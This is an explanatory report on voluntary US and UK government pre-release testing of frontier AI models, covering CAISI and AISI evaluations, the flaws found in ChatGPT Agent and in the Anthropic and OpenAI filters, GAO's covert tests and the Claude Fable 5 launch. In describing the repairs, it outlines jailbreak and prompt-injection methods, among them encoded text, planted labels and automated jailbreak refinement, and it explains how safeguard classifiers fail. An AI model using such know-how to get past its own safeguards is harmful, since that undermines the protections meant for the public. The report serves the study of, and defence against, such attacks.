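# Voluntary government technical support for frontier AI developers during pre-release testing

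## How voluntary government testing before release works

In voluntary government testing before release, a company lets a government agency examine a new frontier AI model, one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, before the public can use it. The agency tries to find out whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or working with dangerous pathogens, and how easily a user could get past the developer's safeguards. It then reports its findings to the developer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) does this testing in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) does it in the United Kingdom.

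The arrangement is voluntary in two respects. The developer chooses whether to give the agency a model to test, and it still decides when and how to release the model, whatever the results. The agency's findings are nonbinding feedback, so a company can legally choose not to act on them. The developer doesn't need approval before release, unlike a drug company, which can't sell a new medicine in the United States until a regulator approves it.

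The agencies don't say, even informally, whether a model should be released. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two agencies then called themselves, warned in their report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether the system was "safe or appropriate for release". The tests have no pass mark. A test like this can affect a release only if the developer learns something new from it or finds it harder to ignore something it already knew.

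### From company pledges to government agreements

The practice grew out of commitments that seven companies made in July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they agreed to test their systems internally and externally before release, with independent experts doing part of the work. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that an accompanying document limited the testing commitment to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". On that wording, the commitment did not cover a new model that only matched the best on the market.

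The UK government was quicker to set up an agency that could do the testing. It founded AISI in November 2023, and GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as the world's first publicly backed AI safety institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers, plans for a San Francisco office and a first set of published results, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. Those results came from publicly available models, but AISI soon began testing unreleased models too. It tested a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and shared the results with its American counterpart.

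That counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and standards and does not license products. On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first such agreements between the US government and AI companies. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute expected access to major new models before and after release, joint research with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and a way to suggest safety improvements. It planned to work closely with AISI on those suggestions.

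Each agreement was a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) described as not legally binding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the deals came amid a growing push for regulation, citing a controversial California bill as an example. The White House had announced the 2023 pledges together with plans for an executive order and legislation. The companies had no legal obligation to volunteer on either occasion, but they may have felt pressure to do so because compulsory rules were in prospect.

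The US AI Safety Institute is part of a standards agency, which has more expertise in measurement than in subjects such as nerve agents. In November 2024 it therefore set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security (including its cybersecurity agency), and the National Institutes of Health. The members lend specialists and facilities, help devise new tests, and take part in joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

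Both institutes changed their names in 2025, and more than the names changed. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave it a mandate centred on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later a minister told Parliament, in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute belonged to the science and technology department in 2024, but by June 2026 the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page placed it in the Cabinet Office.

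The American renaming followed in June 2025 and was the sharper political break. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the secretary complained of censorship and regulation in the guise of national security, and promised that CAISI would serve innovation. But testing remained part of CAISI's mandate, which was to establish voluntary agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also included work that has little to do with a developer's release decisions, such as assessing foreign AI systems and the state of international competition.

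On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The agreements cover assessment both before and after release, and the announcement did not list the models evaluated or the outcomes, so the count is not a measure of how often developers received advice before a launch or followed it.

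### One engagement, step by step

An engagement starts with an agreement, much of which has to deal with confidentiality. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and a list of working attacks on it could help people misuse it until the vulnerabilities are fixed. The agreement therefore needs to specify what each side may keep, show to colleagues and publish. NIST's announcement of the 2024 memoranda gives no confidentiality terms.

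A memorandum of understanding is the least binding option. It records intentions, and neither side can sue if the other stops cooperating. A US federal laboratory can instead sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a form of contract that Congress created in the 1980s. Under it, the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and premises but no money to the company, and it may withhold commercially valuable results from freedom-of-information requests for up to five years. That protection would suit a developer worried about what government files might reveal. Even this contract commits the partners only to the research and gives the laboratory no say over the company's product launches. NIST described the August 2024 deals as memoranda of understanding but called those of May 2026 only "agreements".

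Next, the developer gives the testers access to the model, and the level of access matters more than any other term. At the most limited level, testers send questions through the same kind of interface that customers use and get the same responses customers would. Anthropic reports in the July 2026 edition of its Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices, that outside evaluators work through its programming interface, with settings that prevent storage of the content where eligible. This level of access is useful for testing whether the safeguards hold but poor for measuring what the model can do, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may be unable to write one, or may write one if the request is worded more cleverly.

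For that reason, a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, often requires a version with its protections reduced or removed. NIST reports that developers "frequently" give CAISI such versions. Earlier practice was uneven. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the June 2024 model, contrasted AISI's apparently shallow access at Anthropic with Google DeepMind's practice of letting outside groups turn down or switch off safety filters. The post assumed that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access if it had granted any. The company's silence is weak evidence, but the concern is sound, because an evaluator with shallow access may miss a dangerous ability that users later draw out with more time and better techniques.

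Access can also include documents. A tester who has read how a filter works can target its weak points instead of guessing at them. Some questions about nuclear or biological weapons are themselves secret, so an agency can put them to a model only on a secure system. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce assigned CAISI to lead *unclassified* evaluations. Eleven months later, Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments, though NIST says only that the agreements support such testing. Outsiders cannot check classified results, and under Executive Order 14409 even the threshold of cyber capability that makes a model a "covered frontier model" is classified.

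NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four techniques that the staff used in 2024 once they had access to the model. The simplest is to ask the model questions with known answers. In agent tasks, the model works step by step towards a goal, using software tools on a virtual computer. In qualitative probing, an expert watches the model work to learn where it is strong and where it gets stuck. In red teaming, specialists try to write jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer what its safeguards should block.

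Agent tasks need the most preparation. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, the available tools and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a proposed action, the software carries it out in a sealed environment, and the result goes into the next message. This loop repeats until the model succeeds or runs out of steps. If the software garbles the model's commands, the model will score badly regardless of its ability. So US AISI and UK AISI first ran a practice set of tasks, reviewed the results by hand, and corrected the prompts and the environment before running the full set.

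AISI also measured how much human help the model needed. When the model failed a hacking task on its own, a tester might describe the vulnerability to it and see whether it could do the rest, or might edit its output at the point where it got stuck. This is closer to how a real attacker would work, since an attacker can also help the model when it fails.

The agency then reports privately to the developer. In both joint tests of 2024, the institutes shared initial findings before the company released the model, which is the only time findings can inform the release. The developer decides how to respond, and can fix a flaw, ask for a retest, dispute the finding or proceed without changes. Any publication comes last. The institutes published their findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after its release and on OpenAI's o1 thirteen days after, but AISI did not publish its biology findings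 in either case.

### Two tests from late 2024

The two governments published a lot about their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The scores are out of date as measures of AI capability, but the published material is still a useful record of what this kind of support consists of.

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the Sonnet exercise took place less than eight weeks after Anthropic signed its US memorandum, and that its results were the first the two institutes released together. The exercise covered biology, cyber, software and AI development, and safeguards. The o1 exercise covered the same areas except safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records that the US institute also brought in specialists for o1, from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on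 cyber, and from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security on biology. The cyber specialists provided a review that a developer would have trouble buying on the open market, reading transcripts of the models' attempts and giving opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the models were strong or weak.

Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with reference models already on sale. The reasoning is that a new model adds little danger if it can do no more than what a criminal can already rent. The main scores were these:

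| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks, technical non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking tasks, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
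| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The hacking scores are the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, on the theory that an attacker can keep trying until something works. "Apprentice" means someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. The machine-learning test is scored from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the largest improvement humans had achieved.

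Sonnet looked like a modest step up from its predecessors, and o1 mostly performed about as well as the reference models, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model could. In biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Sonnet did worse than human experts at planning molecular cloning, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures. It matched them at reading tables and, with software tools, did slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Without the tools it did much worse on the sequences, so testing it without them would have understated what it could do for a well-equipped user.

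The table also shows how much these numbers depend on the set-up. The four reference models for o1 were the upgraded Sonnet, the older Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o, in other words the same four models, in the same versions, that the institutes had run for the Sonnet report. In that report the best of the four scored 57% on the machine-learning test; in the o1 report the best scored 49%. On general reasoning the best score went up, from 47% to 58%. Unless the institutes left some models out of particular tests, it was the tests that changed in those few weeks, because the models had not. The apprentice-level score of the upgraded Sonnet rose from 36% of 14 tasks to 46% of 13, which is what five successes and six successes come to. (The o1 report is not even consistent about o1 on these tasks: its opening summary gives 46% and its results section 36%, the figure that NIST also used.)

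The US institute tested Sonnet's safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. AISI added jailbreaks of its own and could routinely get around the safeguards. NIST noted that both results agreed with earlier research on other AI systems.

Anthropic received these findings before it released the model on October 22, 2024. NIST's summaries of this test and the o1 test don't mention any resulting fix, delay or restriction, and neither do the companies' own documents. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* notes that the joint testing took place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) notes the same for o1 and states that it does not include the evaluations. There may have been little to act on. If every comparable model is vulnerable to the same jailbreaks and the new one is only slightly more capable, the findings give a developer no special reason to hold it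 back. Or the companies may have made changes without reporting them publicly.

### What a short test cannot establish

The institutes acknowledged limits to their work that affect how much weight a developer should give their advice. The main one is that a short test can show the minimum a model can do but not the maximum. If a model fails to break into a target machine, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used a clumsy prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. In the technical report on o1, AISI acknowledged that it could not assess the upper limit of the model's capabilities in the time available (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The testers had tried only one agent design in the cyber tests. They had also spent far less on running the models than a human doing the same tasks would have cost, so a better-funded user could have got more out of them.

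AISI's hacking challenges in the o1 exercise covered a narrow range of difficulty. Most were at non-expert or apprentice level, two were at expert level, and none represented the skill of a nation state. Such a test can show that a model has reached apprentice level, but it shows very little about a model far above that level, except that the tasks have become too easy.

A high score is only indirect evidence that a model could cause harm, because multiple-choice questions about laboratory work are a proxy for the work itself. For stronger evidence, the US institute recommended human uplift studies, in which people carry out practical biological tasks in a real laboratory so that researchers can measure how much the AI helps them. These studies take longer than the period before a release allows.

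One jailbreak that works proves that a model's safeguards have a hole, but failed attempts only rule out the jailbreaks that were tried. US AISI and UK AISI expected users to find more ways past Sonnet's protections after release, because users would outnumber the testers and have more time.

The model tested may differ from the one released. The institutes examined an early version of o1 that lacked the full set of mitigations OpenAI planned for the public release. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which the testers had to work around. Early testing gives the developer time to act on the findings, while waiting for a nearly final model leaves little time to address serious findings before launch. More staff and better tools would ease this trade-off but not remove it.

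### Four effects to look for, and the problem of cause

Government testing can change a release in four ways. The developer may fix the model or its safeguards, give the model to a small set of selected users before or instead of the general public, delay the release, or withhold the model altogether. A new filter might take a few days of engineering, while withholding a model means giving up the revenue that was supposed to pay for training it. Fixes are therefore likely to be much more common than withheld models, even if all the advice is excellent.

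Limited releases, delays and withheld models also differ in how easily outsiders can detect them. Anyone can observe a limited release. Outsiders can detect a delay only if someone had announced a release date. Withheld models are even harder to detect. In May 2026, NIST reported that CAISI had evaluated leading models that "remain unreleased". Developers may have shelved some of these models, but more likely they were still preparing them for release.

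A government test may not have caused a change that follows it, because government testers are seldom the only people testing a model. Developers run their own evaluations during the same weeks and also bring in private testers. For the upgraded Sonnet, Anthropic also engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. If three teams find the same jailbreak, the developer would have repaired it without the government's help. The developer's own rules can also require a change. Anthropic says its safety policy calls for additional safeguards once a model reaches certain capability thresholds, so a model that crosses a threshold in the company's internal tests would get those safeguards whatever CAISI or AISI reported.

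Some changes made before release would have happened without the testing. OpenAI already planned to give the public version of o1 more protections than the version the institutes saw, so someone comparing the two could easily credit the testers with the improvement. A company may also limit a release because it is short of computing power, and willingly let people think it was being careful.

It is also possible to underestimate the effect of testing. A developer that knows government hackers will examine its model in March may well fix the obvious holes in February, and then the test finds nothing and appears to have had no effect. Where a government holds a reserve power (a binding legal power it might use if a company refuses its advice), it can also be hard to tell whether a company complied because of the technical findings or only because of that power.

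Some cases offer better evidence that testing influenced a developer than the order of events does. The most convincing evidence would be a specific flaw that the agency found and the developer had missed, a repair aimed at that flaw, and a retest confirming that the repair worked, with both parties giving the same account. Fixes can sometimes meet this standard because it is possible to check whether a flaw is gone. Decisions to limit, delay or withhold a model are harder to attribute to testing, because they usually have several reasons and only the developer knows how much each one counted.

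## Flaws found and fixed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

The best public evidence that government testing has changed an AI product came out on September 12, 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that CAISI and AISI had found in their systems and what the companies had done about them. The agencies endorsed these accounts but added very little. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' posts for details.

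These accounts come from four organisations that all had a reason to present the work favourably. The companies want customers to trust their products, and the agencies need the companies to keep giving them access. None of the four cites an outside check of the fixes. Still, a company has little to gain from inventing a flaw in its own product, and the agencies publicly endorsed accounts they could have corrected.

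### A way to take over ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, 2025, carries out tasks for its user. It works in a browser on a remote computer, can run code, and can draw on the user's files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent obeys them as if they came from the user. An injection could do more damage than in earlier products because the agent had more tools at once.

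OpenAI had looked for this problem before launch, when its staff and several cybersecurity organisations attacked the product. In the company's own tests, the model ignored stray instructions on text web pages in 99.5% of cases, but it resisted only 67% of attacks that tried to make it fetch sensitive data for the attacker. These figures are for the model alone, without the filters and confirmation steps around it. So OpenAI knew that some injections would fool the model, and it relied on those safeguards to stop them.

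CAISI's team used its access to the agent before launch to learn how it worked, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain conditions, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computers the agent could reach in that session and to impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

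At first the two flaws looked harmless because the product's other security measures seemed to stop an attacker from using them. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this view to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI. The post is the better source because CyberScoop was reporting on it. If the post is right, the discovery depended on CAISI's testers continuing to work on flaws they had already judged useless to an attacker.

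The team then combined the two flaws, both of a kind familiar from ordinary software, with a hijacking attack on the AI agent. The combination got past OpenAI's AI-based protections and worked about half the time, which is enough for an attacker who can try it on many users. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the vulnerabilities.

CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerability within one business day. The fix came after public release, so it could not have delayed the launch. OpenAI says the exercise took place in July, which suggests that the vulnerability was publicly exposed for two weeks at most. OpenAI does not say whether anyone else had found it.

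This is good evidence that the government's work made a difference, because OpenAI's staff and several outside firms had already examined the product for prompt injections, and the vulnerability was still there after launch. OpenAI credits the discovery to the mix of expertise on CAISI's team, which covered both conventional hacking and AI agents. OpenAI reports that it fixed the flaws but doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

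### AISI and OpenAI's biology safeguards

AISI began working with OpenAI earlier, in May 2025, on a different danger, that someone might use ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 to help make a biological weapon. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT Agent could meaningfully help a novice do this. As a precaution, it treated the product as if it could, and its own safety policy then required special safeguards. OpenAI would have built these safeguards without AISI, but AISI could affect how well they worked.

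The safeguards had several layers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions on research that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then screened those conversations to determine whether the user could see the answer. In a deliberately difficult test, this second model caught 84% of the dangerous material. OpenAI also scanned conversations for signs of misuse and banned the users responsible.

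AISI tried to find universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across most questions in a field. It had prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and other inside information, including the monitoring model's written reasoning. In each round of testing, AISI attacked a prototype and OpenAI then strengthened it. The teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August, and OpenAI set up special test configurations based on AISI's findings.

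The early rounds used o3, an older OpenAI model, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Much of the protection is outside the model, so testers can start attacking it before the new model is ready, which gives them more time before a launch.

By the launch of ChatGPT Agent, four rounds of testing had found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI had patched all seven. CAISI had early access too, and OpenAI doesn't say which institute found which attacks, but it praises only AISI for thorough work. Over the whole period to August, AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. That count is higher partly because it also covers GPT-5 and includes faults that were not universal jailbreaks.

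Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product's code, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained the classifiers further. Some faults were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave the system without triggering moderation. A better classifier would not have fixed these faults, because the content never reached it. OpenAI also used AISI's universal jailbreaks to test later versions of its monitoring.

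Most of AISI's work, unlike CAISI's, led to fixes before public release. But when ChatGPT Agent launched, OpenAI was still planning to send AISI the updated system for further testing, so the public got the last patches before AISI had checked them. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of the collaboration. Universal attacks were still possible, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

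The qualifier "probably" is needed because OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI's tests. OpenAI tested the bans separately by sending two days of its own testers' traffic through the review process, and reviewers banned every tester who had been active. This suggests that bans would catch people who ask openly dangerous questions all day, but it is weaker evidence that they would stop a patient attacker with several accounts.

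OpenAI's other testers might eventually have found some of the flaws that AISI found, but they probably would not have found all seven before the launch. Sixteen specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI, a private research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which beat only some of the layers. AISI had months and much deeper access, and it found complete bypasses.

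OpenAI doesn't mention moving either product's launch date. It describes the work with AISI as a continuing effort to improve the safeguards, separate from any particular launch. This arrangement lets the developer keep fixing flaws, but it also makes a delayed launch less likely, since a flaw found late can wait for the next round.

### The filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that detect and block jailbreaks. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the filters on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before deployment, and that testing continued afterwards. During critical phases, the teams were in touch daily. The testers could see the filters' scores for each attempt, so they could tell whether failed attacks were getting closer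 to success.

Some of the testers' attacks planted hidden instructions or false labels that the filter accepted as genuine. Others encoded harmful text or scattered it through harmless material so that the filter did not detect it. The testers also built software that improves a weak jailbreak step by step, and used it to produce an effective universal jailbreak.

Anthropic patched the first kind and made its filters better at recognising disguised text. One universal jailbreak encoded harmful exchanges in a way that Anthropic's standard detection missed, and the company "fundamentally" restructured its safeguards in response. CyberScoop attributed the change to the jailbreak's severity. Anthropic said a patch would have stopped only that exploit and left the system open to others of the same type. It doesn't describe the new structure, presumably to avoid helping attackers.

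Anthropic's account is less useful than OpenAI's for judging how testing affected releases. The company says testers found vulnerabilities before and after deployment but doesn't date any of them, so the restructuring may have come before or after Claude Opus 4's public release. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flaws, success rates or repair times, or mention any change to a launch date. In September 2025 it was still using the jailbreak from the automated system to improve its safeguards, so at least one known weakness may have remained in models already in public use.

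In his December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Xander Davies said his team had found a number of attacks, reported them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped to fix them.

### A nuclear filter built without sharing secrets

In all of these cases, a good enough private team could in principle have found the flaws that the government found. Nuclear weapons are different because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about how to design or make them secret in the United States from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. OpenAI could hire biologists to judge whether an answer was dangerous, but an AI company can't hire a retired weapons designer to write an answer key, because the designer would be committing a crime. If a model produced a working design, the company's staff wouldn't know that it worked.

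Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude models in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Such a list can be useful without including the secrets that the indicators point to. NNSA wrote it at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff, who used it to build a classifier.

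While testing the classifier, NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used invented conversations. Anthropic generated hundreds of concerning and harmless test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

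In this test the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning. The classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of concerning prompts it missed, and those made up 3.8% of all prompts (3.8/5.2 ≈ 73%). The share in real traffic is far lower, because almost nobody who talks to Claude is trying to build a nuclear weapon.

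The absence of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. If Anthropic used 400 prompts, only about 108 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would get through 108 of them without an error about one time in nine. Even a much lower error rate would produce many false alarms in practice. If one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, then in a million conversations it would catch nine or ten dangerous ones and raise about a thousand false alarms.

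Anthropic got false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. While nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that only discussed those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's red teamers, who didn't know it was running. The company gives no error rate for real traffic.

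Anthropic added the classifier to a service that was already running, so there was no launch to delay. But the classifier is probably the clearest example of support that a company couldn't have replaced by spending more money. Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association, though each developer would decide whether to use it.

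### How long the repaired safeguards last

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared how hard it was to get past two leading models' safeguards against biological misuse. The models were released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to get past the first model's safeguards, using a jailbreak that was already public. The second model took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak, or about 40 times the effort.

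That is real progress, but it started from almost nothing, and seven hours is one working day for one expert. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It had also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it got were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards at all. (A model can comply and still be wrong, or give an answer that a novice can't follow, so AISI cautions that compliance may not indicate risk.)

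Government testers weren't solely responsible for the 40-fold rise. AISI doesn't name the two models, which may come from different companies, and it attributes the progress to extra layers of safeguards as well as to greater efforts to find and fix jailbreaks. Its own reports are only part of those efforts. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a standard capability test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. Resistance seemed to depend more on how much work the company had put into defence. This gives some support to the case for outside help, because it suggests that developers can't simply wait for more intelligent models to be harder to jailbreak.

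Companies have put most of that work into biology. Davies said one model took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. OpenAI reported stronger safeguards on GPT-5, while SC Media reported that at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken the model after its release on August 7. These reports can both be true if the researchers were asking about subjects other than biology. Davies also warned that attackers improve along with defenders, and that a lasting solution is a long way off.

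### The covert tests of spring 2026

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, tested whether an attacker with no special access could get past the safeguards of released AI systems. In spring 2026 its investigators tried to get attack plans out of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. MeriTalk reports that they randomly assigned two of the systems to a scenario involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four systems refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past the safeguards of each one and had usable information in less than 12 hours.

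GAO published the results on November 18, 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* lists the versions GAO tested, which included Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series. CAISI and AISI had helped strengthen the safeguards of these same model families in 2025.

Neither scenario involved biology, where OpenAI and AISI had concentrated their work, so the results do not show that the repairs had failed. In the design that OpenAI described in July 2025, the first classifier passed on only conversations about biology, so a question about explosives would never have reached the stronger monitor behind it. GAO's results fit Davies's description, a few months earlier, of strong protection in a narrow area and much weaker protection outside it.

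The tests also have limits as evidence of danger. GAO called the plans "largely viable" after consulting experts and visiting sites, but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* notes that they contained errors, including inaccurate maps and a date when the target event wasn't taking place. The investigators had also drawn on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contribution from the investigators', and Anthropic objected that it didn't compare the results with what a person could find without AI. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but considered it outside the investigation's scope. It also conceded that it had run too few trials to establish statistical significance or rank the four systems.

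These objections concern how much the chatbots would help a terrorist more than whether the safeguards worked. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports one company's breakdown of the results of more than 300 of the investigators' prompts, as described by GAO's Kevin Walsh. About a third received harmless answers, a third were refused, and others were redirected to something safer. But an attacker doesn't need every prompt to work, and the investigators still got what they sought.

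Unlike AISI's tests, which use inside information and have bans disabled, covert testing measures what an ordinary user can get from a system, but it is less effective at getting flaws fixed. CAISI gave OpenAI a working attack, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. GAO ran its covert tests in the spring, and in October Anthropic was still asking it for any further details. According to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, Anthropic wanted to reproduce the results and possibly use them to strengthen its safeguards. GAO made no recommendations. All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the tests. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which it said generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify that result in its report.

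## Claude Fable 5: voluntary tests, then a compulsory suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after government testers had examined it under the usual voluntary arrangements. Three days later, the US Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, ordered the company to stop foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone.

### One model in two versions

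In April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure companies because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a successor in two versions, Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for the general public. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra filters. When these detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic made the filters overcautious so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly", and it said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

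Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's filters would have had a much better hacking tool than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a test in which models tried to exploit known flaws in part of the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

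The filters work in two stages, like OpenAI's biology safeguards, except that the first stage is a probe that reads the model's internal activity. In a test on flaws in the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns.

### What the testers knew on June 9

AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 for hacking ability, using simulated computer networks that the model had to break through step by step. The model took over one simulated company network in six of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23. It failed to complete a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI judged that the model could attack a small, weakly protected company network once inside, and that it was about as capable as Mythos Preview. None of the simulations included human defenders.

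AISI also attacked the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, its team had a jailbreak that got the model to answer individual questions about subjects such as exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. AISI said the results were interim and came from "a compressed testing window". Because it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks, it warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models based on how long the attacks took. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

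Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI had spent between two and three days on them and was still making progress, so its result neither confirmed nor refuted that expectation. That was a good reason to let AISI finish, but Anthropic launched anyway. It told the public that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and planned to keep working with the institute after launch. Anthropic doesn't report changing the safeguards before launch in response to these findings.

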